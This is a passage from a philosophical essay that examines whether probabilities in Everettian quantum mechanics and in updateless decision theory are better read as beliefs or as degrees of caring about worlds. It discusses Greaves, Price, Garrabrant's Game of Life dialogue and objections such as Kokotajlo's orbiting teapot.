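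A common reply is that ordinary probability has the same problem. David Papineau points out that nobody has a good explanation of why we should act on objective chances, and suggests that Everettians may simply assume that we should act on branch weights too. Price answers that the ordinary case isn't mysterious, because a probability is a guide for people who must decide without knowing what will happen, and using it is no more puzzling than using a map of wells to find water. Papineau's reply shows that we shouldn't demand a proof from Everettians that nobody can give for chances. But it doesn't answer the worry about the legless copy, which arises only when all the outcomes are real.

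Price also objects to adding up welfare across branches. He would think it better to leave each of his seven children $1,000 than to leave six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000, although nobody is worse off under the second will. If branching creates a group of people, a decision about them may call for the same kind of fairness. Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that the beneficiaries of a will are different people, whereas the experimenter's successors are all her. Price thinks this makes no difference, because decision theory requires only that the person choosing cares about the results, as she can even on her deathbed. A further difficulty for Greaves is that the successor who eats the olives never gets the chocolate, whereas someone who endures a painful visit to the dentist later enjoys the benefit herself.

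These objections return to the earlier question of whether the values of worlds simply add up. The philosopher Adam Elga gives a case like that of music and poetry, in which someone who would rather be a physicist than a musician still wants to be a musician in some branches. Wallace replies that ordinary choices can look similar, as when he tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets his last piece of chocolate, and that the fairness of the toss can be counted as part of the outcome. If the agent forgets how she chose, her successor on a branch where she is a musician will want to switch to physics, but this shows only that the successor doesn't share her predecessor's interest in variety.

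Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, makes a related point about a later version of Wallace's proof, which includes an axiom that an agent's plans must agree with her successors' preferences. Finkelstein imagines an agent who wants her successors to do about equally well. Given equal weights, she would rather they get $2 and $3 than $1 and $4. Her successors don't share this concern, so they may upset her plans. Finkelstein replies that the same is true of somebody who follows the Born rule, because she cares about the weights of her successors' branches and they don't, and most people don't know the weight of their own branch.

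Price's earlier paper describes an agent, Heretic, who cares about two equally weighted branches of a measurement on an atom as though their weights were 1/3 and 2/3. She prefers to bet on the branch she counts as heavier, even if erasure would make the two bets end in the same overall state. Price concludes that Wallace's symmetry argument assumes the Born rule in order to prove it. On the caring reading, however, Heretic's preference is odd. After erasure, both bets leave the same people with the same money, so she can't prefer one of them for anybody's sake. She would have to care how each successor came to be there, even though no trace of that history remains. The legless copy is a better objection because it requires only ordinary sympathy.

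### Can care support a belief about physics?

Even if the experimenter should care about branches in proportion to their weights, she may not be able to learn the weights from her results. Suppose one Everettian hypothesis assigns the outcome "up" a weight of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.5. She measures ten identical atoms and gets "up" nine times. Both hypotheses imply with certainty that someone gets this result.

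Greaves originally answered that the experimenter should revise her confidence as though the weights were chances. Before the measurement, the odds at which she will bet on up depend on how much she cares about her up successor. If she later revises her confidence in the theory by some other rule, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that lose money on every branch. Greaves acknowledged that this argument doesn't work against someone who says the result is irrelevant and doesn't revise her confidence at all.

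Greaves's paper on the epistemic problem argues that the usual justifications for updating also apply to people who don't know whether the universe branches. By then, an argument close to one of Wallace's had persuaded her that talk of uncertainty before branching may be legitimate, but she maintained that the defence of Everett's theory doesn't need it.

Greaves and Myrvold (2008) take up the same problem in *Everett and evidence*, and their solution relies on what they call a quasi-credence. Eleanor March explains it in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, an undated paper that cites work from 2022. The agent's quasi-credence in an event is p given either a theory on which the event has a chance of p or a theory on which it happens on branches with total weight p. She then updates in the ordinary way.

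In the example, the branches with nine ups out of ten have a total weight of 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.387, if up has weight 0.9, and 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0098, if up has weight 0.5. If she began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses, she ends up about 97.5% confident in the first. As results accumulate, her quasi-credences settle around the frequency she observes, just as her credences would if the theory were about chances.

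The quasi-credence mixes belief about which theory is true with care about what happens if it is. A critic can therefore ask why a result should be surprising because the experimenter cared little about it. Under Price's rival rule, it isn't surprising at all. Any result supports a theory that makes every result certain over one that gives that result only a chance. Greaves rejects this as absurd, but Price defends it with a variant of Sleeping Beauty. Depending on a coin toss, she wakes either on one randomly chosen day out of five or on all five, without remembering earlier wakings. On waking, she learns that it is Thursday. It seems she should favour the hypothesis of five wakings by five to one, and she would have reached the same conclusion on any other day. If branches work like wakings, the evidence always favours branching. Price suggests that this absurd conclusion counts against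 Everett's theory, though he admits that this may be too strong.

His other complaint is that the reasoning is circular. Evidence was supposed to show which weights are correct, but Greaves's argument about the bookmaker assumes that the experimenter already has betting odds, which on Greaves's account come from the weights. This is less of a problem for someone who already accepts that she should care in line with the true weights, whatever they are, because she can then learn those weights from her results. Price's sceptic sees no reason to care in that way, and the experiment doesn't provide one.

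Dawid and Thébault (2014) criticised the Deutsch-Wallace and Greaves-Myrvold approaches together. As March reconstructs their argument, some branches must have results far from what the Born rule predicts, and people there would have to follow the theorem against their evidence. On ordinary branches the evidence already supports betting by the Born rule, so the theorem is unnecessary. March replies that the theorem says only how to bet if Everett's theory is true, so people on the unusual branches can lose confidence in the theory and bet differently. She adds that the theorem is needed because it makes the Born rule a prediction of the theory, and without that prediction observed frequencies couldn't confirm the theory. Her reply seems right, but it brings back the question of whether to accept the axioms, including the one that Greaves couldn't justify independently.

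### Greaves's agent and the updateless agent

Dai's caring reading resembles Greaves's, which is several years older, but there is no established link between them, and the resemblance doesn't show that he took the idea from her. The two readings also differ in ways that limit how much of one can be applied to the other.

Greaves's agent can base its caring weights on amplitudes, which are physical quantities. Amplitudes also determine how parts of a quantum state interfere with each other, whatever anyone cares about. No comparable quantity assigns weights to complete possible worlds. Solomonoff's simplicity weighting is a substitute, but it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. So the updateless agent can't defend its weights by saying that they match something in nature. Greaves can, but still had to treat the link between weight and care as nearly basic.

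Everett's branches are also all actual. Greaves asks the experimenter to care about people who will exist, and Price objects that she shouldn't neglect any of them, because they are real. If all possible worlds are real, as Dai supposes, Price's objection also applies to the updateless agent, because somebody in a world with a tiny care weight suffers as much as anybody else. If other possible worlds aren't real, nobody suffers in them, but Greaves's argument gives no reason to care about them, because it relies on the experimenter's successors being real. Price assumes that decision theory doesn't restrict what people care about "other than that it be real", which rules out caring about the partner in some acausal trades, who isn't real.

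Finally, Greaves's agent cares about her own successors, which can make her act like someone who updates. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with an evenly weighted quantum measurement. Before the measurement, the experimenter, like the selfish person who is about to be copied, wants her tails successor to pay because she cares equally about both successors. Afterwards the tails successor has no such reason to pay, because on Greaves's account each successor has the relation that matters in survival to the experimenter but not to the other successor. The heads successor, who wins the prize, exists but isn't part of the tails successor's future.

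Price points out that the caring measure could cover anyone whose welfare one cares about in future branches, not just one's own successors. This removes the selfishness but still doesn't lead the loser to pay, since the winner is on a branch that has already split off. She would pay only if her concern for a branch also survived the split, which the updateless agent assumes but Greaves's theory doesn't require.

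## A simulated world that is never run: preferences without existence

Price lets people care about anything, as long as it is real. Scott Garrabrant dropped that condition in a short dialogue posted on LessWrong in February 2014. He wrote that he hoped to share this view or, more likely, to learn from readers why it was completely wrong.

### Hoping for creatures nobody will meet

In the dialogue between A and B, B speaks for Garrabrant. A tells B about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. If the grid starts with a solid square of 2,791 by 2,791 live cells, A says, creatures eventually evolve on it. (Garrabrant notes that this isn't true.) After about 1.6 quadrillion steps they have a civilisation, and one of them has worked out how to build a device that would empty their universe. Others are trying to stop him. A's team has simulated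 the grid up to this moment.

B hopes the creatures survive, and A keeps changing the story. First A makes the project secret, so B will never learn what happened. B still hopes, because he has preferences about other universes whether or not he hears how they turn out. Then A says that the team has cancelled the simulation. B still hopes, and explains that he was talking about the mathematical laws that govern the creatures' world and what those laws would produce if followed for long enough, not about the computer. Next A says that the creatures live under a different set of rules, which take millions of bits to describe. B still hopes they survive, "but not nearly as much". Finally A supposes that he lied and that nobody ever ran these simulations. B would still rather find life under the simple rules than under the complicated ones.

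A suspects that B is using Solomonoff's simplicity weighting, but B denies it. B says that even if our universe were the only thing that existed, he would want the laws of mathematics to give rise to long and happy lives from simple beginnings. A finds that he wants this too, but gives it almost no weight compared with what he wants for things that really exist. B replies that he doesn't think this kind of existence is a real thing.

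The first change in the story is easy to accept, since people hope that an expedition gets home even if they will die before any news arrives. Cancelling the simulation is harder to accept, because B defends his hope partly by saying that such a world would be beautiful even if nobody ran it. A chess problem can also be beautiful if nobody plays it, but nobody cares about its pawns for their own sake. Wishing the creatures well takes more than admiring the pattern they belong to, and A's remark about things that really exist fairly describes what many people think is missing.

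Hoping is also somewhat odd here, because the rules and the starting square already determine whether the creatures survive, just as a distant digit of pi is already determined. B's wish can guide his conduct only where his own decision is part of the mathematics. At the end of the dialogue he says that it is, because his decision is the output of a procedure, and that he has the power to change "my own little piece of mathematics".

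### A multiverse without degrees of reality

Garrabrant starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure is a universe as real as ours. He accepts this collection or a larger one, but denies that any part of it exists more than another. He gave one reader three reasons. A measure of existence feels arbitrary to him, since he doubts that the nature of reality depends on something as clumsy as a Turing machine. Such a measure would also restrict the multiverse to worlds that somebody can put a measure on, whereas the collection of all mathematical structures is too large even to be a set. And it would have to come from outside all the individual universes.

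Garrabrant's care weights also face the second problem. A reader pointed out that the weights need a finite total if he wants to compare policies over all worlds. Garrabrant agreed, saying that a finite mind like his can look at only a small piece of the multiverse. He found this sad but not arbitrary, because the limit comes from him rather than from the universe.

Another reader asked what people mean, on this view, when they say that Paris exists and Tolkien's city of Minas Tirith doesn't. Garrabrant said they mean that Paris is somewhere in the visible universe. So "exists" keeps its everyday use, which is to describe where things are in relation to the speaker. The reader accepted something like this, but noted that he could still call nearly all of Tegmark's universes nonexistent, and that he didn't have to share Garrabrant's preferences about them.

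Abram Demski asked what looks like the central question, which is what would follow if existence turned out to be real and in limited supply. He also said that he would change how he cares about things if he became convinced that all possibilities exist equally. B assures A that giving up existence "all adds up to normality", but for Demski it doesn't. He treats the matter as a hypothesis that evidence could support. He mentions a book by Russell Standish that tries to derive the basic equation of quantum mechanics from assumptions about an ideal observer. A successful derivation would impress him, but he thinks Standish assumes the equation's complex numbers when he should derive them.

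### Which believer B agrees with

B says that caring more about simple worlds is exactly equivalent to believing that they are likelier to exist. This holds for bets within our world, as it did for Garrabrant's biased coin. But A, who treats the prior as a belief, would stop giving weight to the creatures' survival once he was sure that their world isn't real, and B would not. A asks whether B then cares more about our world than about the one on the grid. B doesn't know, because he isn't sure which is simpler, but he says it hardly matters because he can change our world far more easily, so he spends his effort here.

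B's ordinary behaviour therefore depends on his having little influence elsewhere. One reader tried to find some influence by imagining that three people simulate you, one neuron by neuron, one molecule by molecule, and one down to the quantum level. The three versions nearly always decide alike, so if you are the most detailed one, your choice is correlated with that of a much simpler version, whose world you care about far more.

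If the simpler world's description is 20 bits shorter than your world's, its weight is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as large. Suppose an act destroys everything of value in your world, while the corresponding act in the simpler world improves that world by a hundred-thousandth of that amount. The weighted gain is 1,048,576 × 0.00001, or about 10.5, which outweighs the loss of 1. Garrabrant thought the reader's idea plausible, but said that nobody understands these things well enough to sacrifice our own world for others. He also suspected that knowing you are in the more complex world would make your decision too different from that of your counterpart in the simpler one. That may well be so, but it only casts doubt on your influence over the simpler world, and the weights would still favor the sacrifice if you had that influence.

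B's choices also match a believer's only if the believer already weights worlds by simplicity. Benja Fallenstein, posting as Benya, raised this objection in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), in response to Garrabrant's remark that he would behave much like someone who thought worlds had degrees of reality. Fallenstein argued that if worlds do have such degrees, nobody knows how they are distributed. Space might be infinite and all quantum branches real, while no other mathematical universe exists. Every experience might then occur to some degree, but that degree would surely not depend on program length. Fallenstein would give any single hypothesis of this sort much less than even odds. Garrabrant answered that, if there is a true measure, he finds it reasonably likely that all of it belongs to one universe.

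### Preparing and anticipating

A next complains that B doesn't actually anticipate seeing simple things. B answers that his actions matter more to him in the cases where he sees simple things, so he prepares for those cases, and he asks how that differs from anticipation. A feels that something is different but can't say what.

David Matolcsi takes B's side in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He thinks anticipating an event is just thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't. Anticipating rain is betting some time on it. Being surprised means ending up in a situation you made no plans for, which is like losing that bet.

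How much people prepare for an event, in the ordinary sense, isn't a good measure of how strongly they anticipate it, because it also depends on what is at stake and whether preparing helps. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire at one in a thousand may buy insurance and fit an alarm, yet do nothing about the dull Tuesday she is nearly certain is coming. A prisoner on the morning of his execution anticipates it but has nothing left to prepare.

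To save B's answer, one has to ask how much someone would prepare if the stakes and the usefulness of preparing were the same in every case. Matolcsi's imaginary bets on a happy planet appearing far away are an attempt to do this. Preparation would then depend only on the weight, which A calls a belief and B calls caring. So B can say that anticipation is preparation, but only in a sense of "preparation" that A has no reason to dispute and that doesn't settle their disagreement.

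A participant in the discussion of *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected that people ought to have good reasons for betting one way or another. Talk of anticipation at least suggests a reason, which is that you expect better consequences from betting that way. In a later exchange, someone said they put a high probability on tomorrow's sunrise because the principles behind induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, seem intuitively right, and not because they care especially about worlds with sunrises. B could ask why those principles seem right, and the believer may have no further answer. But the believer can still say that the sun will probably rise even for someone who has stopped caring about anything after midnight. B can't say anything similar about his weight, because it has a meaning only where something matters to him.

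Someone objected more mockingly by asking Garrabrant why he had never walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning. Someone else replied in his defense that the question confuses wanting to win, which is an ordinary preference that everyone in a casino has, with caring about everything else only in the worlds where one wins. Garrabrant's view would allow a gambler to care in the second way, and he might then as well plan as though he were going to win. He would still lose in some worlds, but he would no longer mind what happened to him there.

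Garrabrant said that he might be able to reprogram himself to have different beliefs but didn't want to, just as other people don't try to change their values to be satisfied with whatever is true. His critic insisted that nobody steers their experience into a preferred branch by wishing. Garrabrant replied that there is no single future experience to steer, but that he can improve the experience of his future self in the simple universes. This leaves open whether a gambler who really had the other weights would be making a mistake.

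The only thing A misses may be a feeling. In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, one participant asked another whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he had a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, the first suggested, perhaps he already cared more about simple worlds, and expecting the usual things to happen might be how such caring "could feel from the inside". The second thought this a good point but wasn't satisfied. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and he had experienced the wishes failing. He took those memories as evidence that his experience would always run through an orderly world, which he admitted was much like saying that one simple world is real.

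On Garrabrant's view, the man's memories can't give him a reason to expect the next wish to fail, because equally real versions of him with exactly the same memories live in worlds where it comes true. He plans for it to fail because he cares more about the versions of himself for whom it does.

Fallenstein proposed a stranger test, in which a bell rings and a sonorous voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in Tegmark's multiverse and that the multiverse has no measure. B can't call this unlikely, since it happens to somebody. One reader remarked that a voice announcing the opposite would be just as bizarre, and he would bet on a hallucination or a prank either way. B would do the same, since most of the weight lies on worlds where the voice has some simple cause. It is hard to think of an experience to which A and B would respond differently, but we can't conclude from this whether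 B is astonished.

### Why our world looks simple

A's best question comes late in the dialogue. If simplicity affects only how much we care about a world, and simple worlds are no likelier than others, isn't it extremely unlikely that we would find ourselves in a world that appears simple? B admits that his view gets "a little bit fuzzy" here, but asks by what measure it is unlikely. Calling it unlikely assumes a measure over the possible worlds, and B's position is that there isn't one.

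This is consistent, but it dismisses the question without explaining anything. B's answer is that every kind of observation occurs to someone, and we are among the people who see an orderly world. B could have given the same answer if the sky had been a different colour every second. That may still be the right way to treat a confused question, such as why I am myself and not somebody else. But asking why the world is orderly seems less confused, because a rival who thinks that simple worlds have more reality can answer that we should have expected an orderly one.

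Fallenstein's reconstruction of the view also gives up the idea that seeing an orderly world shows you that you live in one, because all possible experiences occur and plenty of complicated worlds look simple. The prior probability that your world is simple is extremely low, but it is still correct to act as if it were simple, as long as you care enough about what happens in simple worlds.

A reader asked how a prior probability could have any meaning if every world exists. Fallenstein answered that it measures uncertainty about mathematics. One example is the claim that some cellular automaton, describable in at most 10 kilobytes, contains the Earth of early 2014 at a place that another 10-kilobyte program can find. This claim is mathematically true or false, and one can doubt it even while believing that every structure exists. Fallenstein thinks we should consider it probably false before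 we draw any conclusion from our being here. So at least one sense of "unlikely" doesn't rely on a measure of existence, and A could have used it to ask a version of his question.

Another reader thought we should still be surprised to see order, because most complicated worlds also look complicated, so a theory that leads us to expect order has an enormous advantage. Nevin Climenhaga makes a related objection to Tegmark in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He says Tegmark's theory predicts that most observers would be "Boltzmann brains", which are minds that form by chance out of disorder and remember a past that never happened.

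Garrabrant can ask both of them what "most" means when there is no measure. This reply protects him from the objection, but it also means the order we see can't count in his favour. Observed frequencies could support Everett's theory only because its branches had weights that someone would use in updating. Garrabrant has weights too, but he says they represent how much he cares about each world. His view can guide how he acts in an orderly world, but it can't predict one.

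Some readers tried to supply the explanation that B does not give. One proposed counting every mathematical object as exactly one universe. Each lawful universe has many near-copies with the same laws and one tiny exception that nobody inside would ever notice, such as two photons turning into three when they meet at a certain place and second in the year 3243. A shorter set of laws leaves more room for such exceptions within a description of a given length, so simple-looking universes would be the most common.

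A critic replied that there are just as many ways to add an exception everyone would notice, such as a black hole at the same spot. He added that this kind of counting fails for infinite collections. One can construct ten odd numbers for every even number, but this doesn't make a randomly picked number likely to be odd. Garrabrant saw no reason to give every universe an equal count to begin with, since the count depends on the language of the descriptions.

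### Ugly physics and equal care

If a world's prior weight measures how much we care about it, then people in worlds with complicated laws matter less. Several readers found this unfair, and it came to be called "physics racism". One of them thought Garrabrant had confused people's liking for simple laws and elegant mathematics with their concern for creatures that resemble themselves. He wrote that "People are not physics" and argued that a monkey would be just as happy on a complicated cellular automaton as on a simple one, and would never know the difference.

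Wei Dai answered by asking how someone would care for everyone equally. No one can influence static objects, so that person would have to care about processes, which here means programs, and there are infinitely many of them. The obvious method is to consider all the endless tapes that could be fed to a universal Turing machine and give half of one's care to those that begin with 0 and half to those that begin with 1. One then splits each half equally by the second digit, and so on.

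Short programs ignore most of the tape, so they get the largest shares of the tapes, as in Solomonoff's prior. Caring equally about all tapes therefore amounts to weighting worlds by simplicity. Dai suggested that some people might find it more palatable to say that there are more copies of the simple worlds than that some worlds are more real or some people more important.

Garrabrant adopted the calculation but didn't describe it in terms of copies. He said that counting copies requires a measure, and that the only one he recognises is the one he assigns. He is comparing two infinite clusters of universes, not claiming that one person's happiness outweighs that of a million others. Infinite clusters have no fixed sizes to compare, because their members can be matched a million to one in either direction. Anyone who calls his weights unfair therefore needs another measure to judge them by.

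The reply works well against anyone who thinks equal concern obviously means equal weight for each world, since no such weighting exists. It is weaker against the reader with the monkeys. Dai's version reassures him because it puts more people in the simple worlds, but Garrabrant denies that this is a fact. That leaves a decision to spread concern evenly over tapes. One could spread it in some other way, and even the tapes give different results on different machines. When Dai asked what he based the measure on, Garrabrant cited his intuition about caring for everyone equally and the picture of programs as endless strings. He conceded that this wasn't satisfying, but said he had never heard a better account of where anyone's utility function comes from.

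### What evolution could have given us

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) asked how humans could have acquired such weights. If evolution gave us a measure of caring over all possible worlds, he asked, did monkeys, fish or bacteria already have it? Garrabrant was willing to include bacteria, which work on the assumption that chemistry will be the same tomorrow. He said evolution has produced minds that favour simplicity in the worlds where doing so works.

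Slepnev replied that bacteria are adapted to their own environment and not to a mixture of all possible ones. Natural selection resembles updating because it starts with many variants and discards those that don't fit what happens. Even if the process began with a simplicity prior, it has since been shaped by a great deal of evidence about our world, and there is no reason for it to produce a mind that returns to that prior and cares about everything the evidence has ruled out. An organism that used only the updated weights would be more efficient.

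Garrabrant asked whether the complaint would still apply if he cared only about the universes that contain him, weighted by simplicity. He saw no practical difference, because his actions don't change the other universes. Slepnev pointed out that B does care about universes that don't contain him. Garrabrant answered that his decisions are independent of those preferences, so having them brings no evolutionary disadvantage.

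This explains why selection wouldn't remove such weights, but not why anyone would have them. A harmless trait can arise as a by-product, and perhaps a taste for simple explanations, which is useful in our world, extends to worlds where it has no use. But such a by-product could have taken another form or been missing in most people, and A's lukewarm interest in the creatures on the grid suggests that it often is missing.

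Vladimir Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, gives a similar evolutionary account in the discussion of Fallenstein's post. He thinks that selection killed off creatures that expected things to happen because they had never happened before. He admits that this account is circular, because he relies on his own mind's preference for simplicity when he favors an explanation based on evolution in simple worlds over one based on magic in weird worlds. People who believe in induction reason in the same circular way, so this isn't a special problem for the caring reading.

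Garrabrant's answer to Slepnev is also limited, because preferences about other worlds use no resources only as long as nobody acts on them. An agent who plants forests here in return for libraries in a world without him gives up land and labour, and selection could then work against his concern for that world, unless what he gets in return also helps him or his descendants here.

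## An orbiting teapot and a disputed experiment: whether care weights can be wrong

If care weights are values, a person whose weights look absurd may not have made any mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo (kokotajlod) raised this objection to Garrabrant in 2014, in the comments on a post by Fallenstein (Benya). Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had tried to convince himself of a view much like Garrabrant's, but he could not overcome this objection.

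### The man with the teapot

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find, to illustrate a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody has reason to believe. Kokotajlo imagines a man who believes in the teapot and lives in a universe so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere in it. Infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with a teapot between Mars and Jupiter. When challenged, he asks what probability is anyway and says he cares most about those copies. He also says he values every person equally and has only chosen a measure over his copies. Garrabrant gave much the same answer to the charge of unfairness to people in complicated worlds.

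Kokotajlo asked whether the two defences differ in principle. Garrabrant answered "no, at least objectively." From his own point of view, simple things really are more important, and they would stay so even if he changed his mind, just as killing is bad whether or not he thinks it is. So Garrabrant can tell the man that the man is wrong about what matters, and the man can say the same to Garrabrant.

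The trick works for almost any belief. If a claim is true in at least one world consistent with what you have seen, you can put nearly all your weight on the worlds where it is true, and you will act like someone who believes it. Kokotajlo called this a "fully general defense" of any theory. Evidence supports a theory when the theory led us to expect that evidence more than its rivals did, but a theory whose weights can be chosen to suit whatever turns up doesn't lead us to expect anything. Garrabrant had said that giving up existence "adds up to normality". Kokotajlo argued that this doesn't count in the view's favour, because a teapot theory can be made to add up in the same way. He allowed that the view might have other merits.

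The man has less freedom if he follows updateless decision theory, because he must fix his weights before he observes anything. Suppose he gives 0.999 to worlds with a teapot and 0.001 to worlds without one. A space agency then photographs the whole region, and each survey has a 1% chance of missing a teapot that is there. After one empty survey, his next choice can affect only worlds where that survey found nothing. Among these, the worlds with a teapot have a total weight of 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, against 0.001 for the others, so he still plans for a teapot at odds of ten to one. After a second empty survey, the teapot worlds he can still affect have a total weight of about 0.0001, and the odds are ten to one against a teapot.

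To go on acting as if the teapot exists however many surveys fail to find it, he must either have given teapotless worlds no weight from the start or change his weights as the photographs come in. Changing them breaks the rule he claims to follow. Giving those worlds no weight is allowed, and if he really did that, the caring reading gives no grounds for criticizing him.

### Two camps and a collider

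In Kokotajlo's other example, people do fix their weights in advance. He imagines that mathematics has advanced far enough to work out what different simplicity weightings imply, and that society is split over which to use. The two camps disagree about what a huge particle collider will show. Suppose the first camp puts 0.9 of its weight on worlds where a new particle appears, and the second puts 0.1 there. The collider runs and no particle appears. The first camp says that it must be in a more complicated world than it had in mind, and that the result contradicts none of its predictions because it never made any.

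On this view, the camps disagreed about ethics, and Kokotajlo objects that the experiment could neither resolve nor influence that disagreement. Garrabrant didn't reply to this example in the thread.

The objection is right about the weights, though the result would still change what people do. Once the collider has found nothing, both camps can affect only worlds where it found nothing, so both will stop planning for the particle. But the first camp has no reason to adopt the second camp's weighting before the next experiment, where the two may differ again. On the belief reading, an onlooker who began with equal confidence in the two methods would now give the second 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.9, and could tell the first camp that its method had done badly. If her weights expressed concern and were an even blend of the two camps' weights, her arithmetic would be the same.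 She would act mostly by the second camp's weights, but she could tell the first camp only that its concerns differ from hers.

### Weights chosen for comfort

In 2009, a commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised a more tempting version. He complained that the weights used in science allow horrible things to happen to him, such as being killed. If no fact settles which world is real, he asked, why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything happens to work out as he would like? Doing anything else seemed irrational to him.

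The reply was that this presumably isn't his actual prior, because he cares about other worlds too and wants to make decisions that improve them. For the same reason, he doesn't change his utility function so that everything has infinite utility. He would judge any such change by the values he already has. A father who could take a pill to stop caring about his sick daughter would feel better afterwards, but he would refuse it because he wants her to recover.

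The commenter then asked why he should spend energy on an infinity of worlds that are hard to improve when infinitely many others turn out exactly as he wants. He also asked why he should favour roughly simple worlds over worlds where success depends on how much of his skin he has covered in red paint.

Counting worlds doesn't help him, since both collections are infinite. The lucky worlds also matter less to his choice than he thinks, because a world that turns out well whatever he does can't affect that choice, however much weight he gives it. Even with 99% of his weight on such worlds, he would see a doctor for the sake of the other 1%. The red-paint worlds are harder to set aside, because paint does make a difference there. If he doesn't paint himself, it is because he, like nearly everyone, cares very little about those worlds.

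In the same discussion, a participant replying to the commenter explained ordinary wishful thinking as a mistake. Evolution, the participant argued, was too stupid to design a rational decision process. Part of the brain rewards people for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning, and so they miscalculate what their own prior implies. The commenter had also called the simplicity prior alien to the human mind. The reply was that some theorems of number theory are also counterintuitive, yet the integers aren't alien to us.

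Kokotajlo suspected Garrabrant of a kind of wishful thinking too. He said Garrabrant didn't really value simplicity and only wished he did, for the sake of an elegant theory. He was willing to bet that if somebody proved that an objective measure over worlds existed and favoured simplicity, Garrabrant would rejoice and go back to valuing all worlds equally. Garrabrant replied that each world has a single weight, so there are no separate personal and objective weights to add together. A proof that his measure was the objective one would change only its label, and if the true measure turned out to be different, he would adopt it.

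This would be odd to say about a taste, since few people would give up vanilla on hearing a proof that chocolate was correct. Garrabrant compares his weights to a moral code, which a person can believe is subjective and still be ready to correct if an objective one turns up. But he doesn't expect such a proof, so his readiness to accept one doesn't help anyone arguing with him now.

### Beliefs that follow from other beliefs

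In the essay that introduced his biased coin, Garrabrant himself notes that his view seems to leave no sense in which people with different beliefs can be wrong, and he tries to give one.

Garrabrant borrows a distinction from ethics between terminal values, which are things people want for their own sake, and instrumental values, which they want as means to those. On his view, to believe a statement is to care more about the worlds where it is true. The belief is terminal if you care more about those worlds for their own sake. It is instrumental if you hold it because you think it follows from a terminal belief, and you can be wrong about whether it follows.

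His example is someone who gives the biased coin a 50% chance of heads. She has a terminal belief in some form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and infers that this coin will behave as coins have behaved before. The inference fails because she overlooks that Garrabrant picked the coin for a thought experiment. Her 50% is a mistake, though her belief in Occam's razor can't be mistaken if it is terminal.

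Such a mistake can arise between people who care about exactly the same things. Suppose Clara and Tom find an old coin. Both give a weight of 0.99 to worlds where it is fair and 0.01 to worlds where it lands heads 90% of the time. They toss it ten times and get ten heads.

| Worlds | Starting weight | Weight with ten heads, then another head | Weight with ten heads, then a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
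| Coin is fair | 0.99 | 0.00048 | 0.00048 |
| Coin favours heads | 0.01 | 0.00314 | 0.00035 |
| Total | 1 | 0.00362 | 0.00083 |

Someone offers them a bet on the next toss that wins $2 on tails and loses $1 on heads. Clara declines because she cares more than four times as much about the worlds where another head comes up (0.00362) as about those where tails does (0.00083). Tom remembers that he gave the biased worlds only 1%, so he puts the chance of tails at a half and accepts, expecting to gain 50 cents on average. But by the weights he shares with Clara, accepting has a weighted value of 2 × 0.00083 − 0.00362, or about −0.002, and declining has a value of 0. Tom has acted against his own concerns, and Clara can show him this without making any claim about which world is actual.

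Nesov described the weights similarly in the discussion of Fallenstein's post. He wrote that they are subjective, because different agents have different weights, but that each agent's weights are also a standard for it, an ideal that it tries to work out by thinking.

### Where the starting weights differ

Vera gives only one part in a billion of her weight to the worlds where the coin favours heads. After ten heads she still expects tails about half the time, so she accepts the bet that Tom accepted. This is a sensible choice by her weights, although the same bet on the same evidence was a blunder for Tom.

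Their disagreement wouldn't last if the coin kept landing heads. Each head multiplies the biased worlds' weight, relative to the fair ones, by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. The biased worlds overtake the fair ones on the eighth head for Clara and on the thirty-sixth for Vera. Differences like this eventually stop mattering, however one interprets the weights.

No run of heads will convince someone that the coin is biased if they give the biased worlds no weight. Someone who favours worlds where the future reverses the past will grow surer of tails with every head. If those weights are terminal, neither person has made a mistake by Garrabrant's test.

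Matolcsi accepts something like this. He imagines a person who cares only about worlds with a teapot floating in the asteroid belt. He would think this silly and suggest that the person read more philosophy, meditate a little, or play with a toddler and ask whether the teapot changes how much that matters. If the person still held the view afterward, Matolcsi says he couldn't argue with it. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post of his series, he writes that he doesn't believe in objective morality but does think some ways of deciding are better than others by his own values, many of which he admits confuse him. Reflection can therefore correct a person's weights, as well as the conclusions drawn from them, if the person was unclear about the weights to begin with.

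This raises a difficulty for Garrabrant's distinction, which assumes that each of us has some definite terminal beliefs. Dai warned in the same 2014 discussion that we first need to know what it means for people to have certain values, since we are "not decision-theoretic agents with built-in utility functions". Suppose Tom answers Clara that he cares equally about heads and tails on this particular toss, for its own sake, and never cared about fair and biased coins as such. His answer is consistent with the ten heads, so Clara can only look at how he behaves elsewhere. If he grows suspicious of a die that always shows six and avoids a restaurant after three bad meals, he does learn from repetition, and his story about the coin looks like an excuse. If his habits show no pattern, it may simply be unclear whether he made a mistake. The reply to the wishful thinker has the same weakness, because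 it also assumes there is a fact about which weights are really his.

### Bigfoot in the next room

Most people want to say more than this to a friend who is badly wrong. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives the example of someone telling him there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. He finds the view that probabilities are personal opinions appealing, but he thinks this estimate must be wrong in some important sense, unlike a preference for vanilla over chocolate ice cream.

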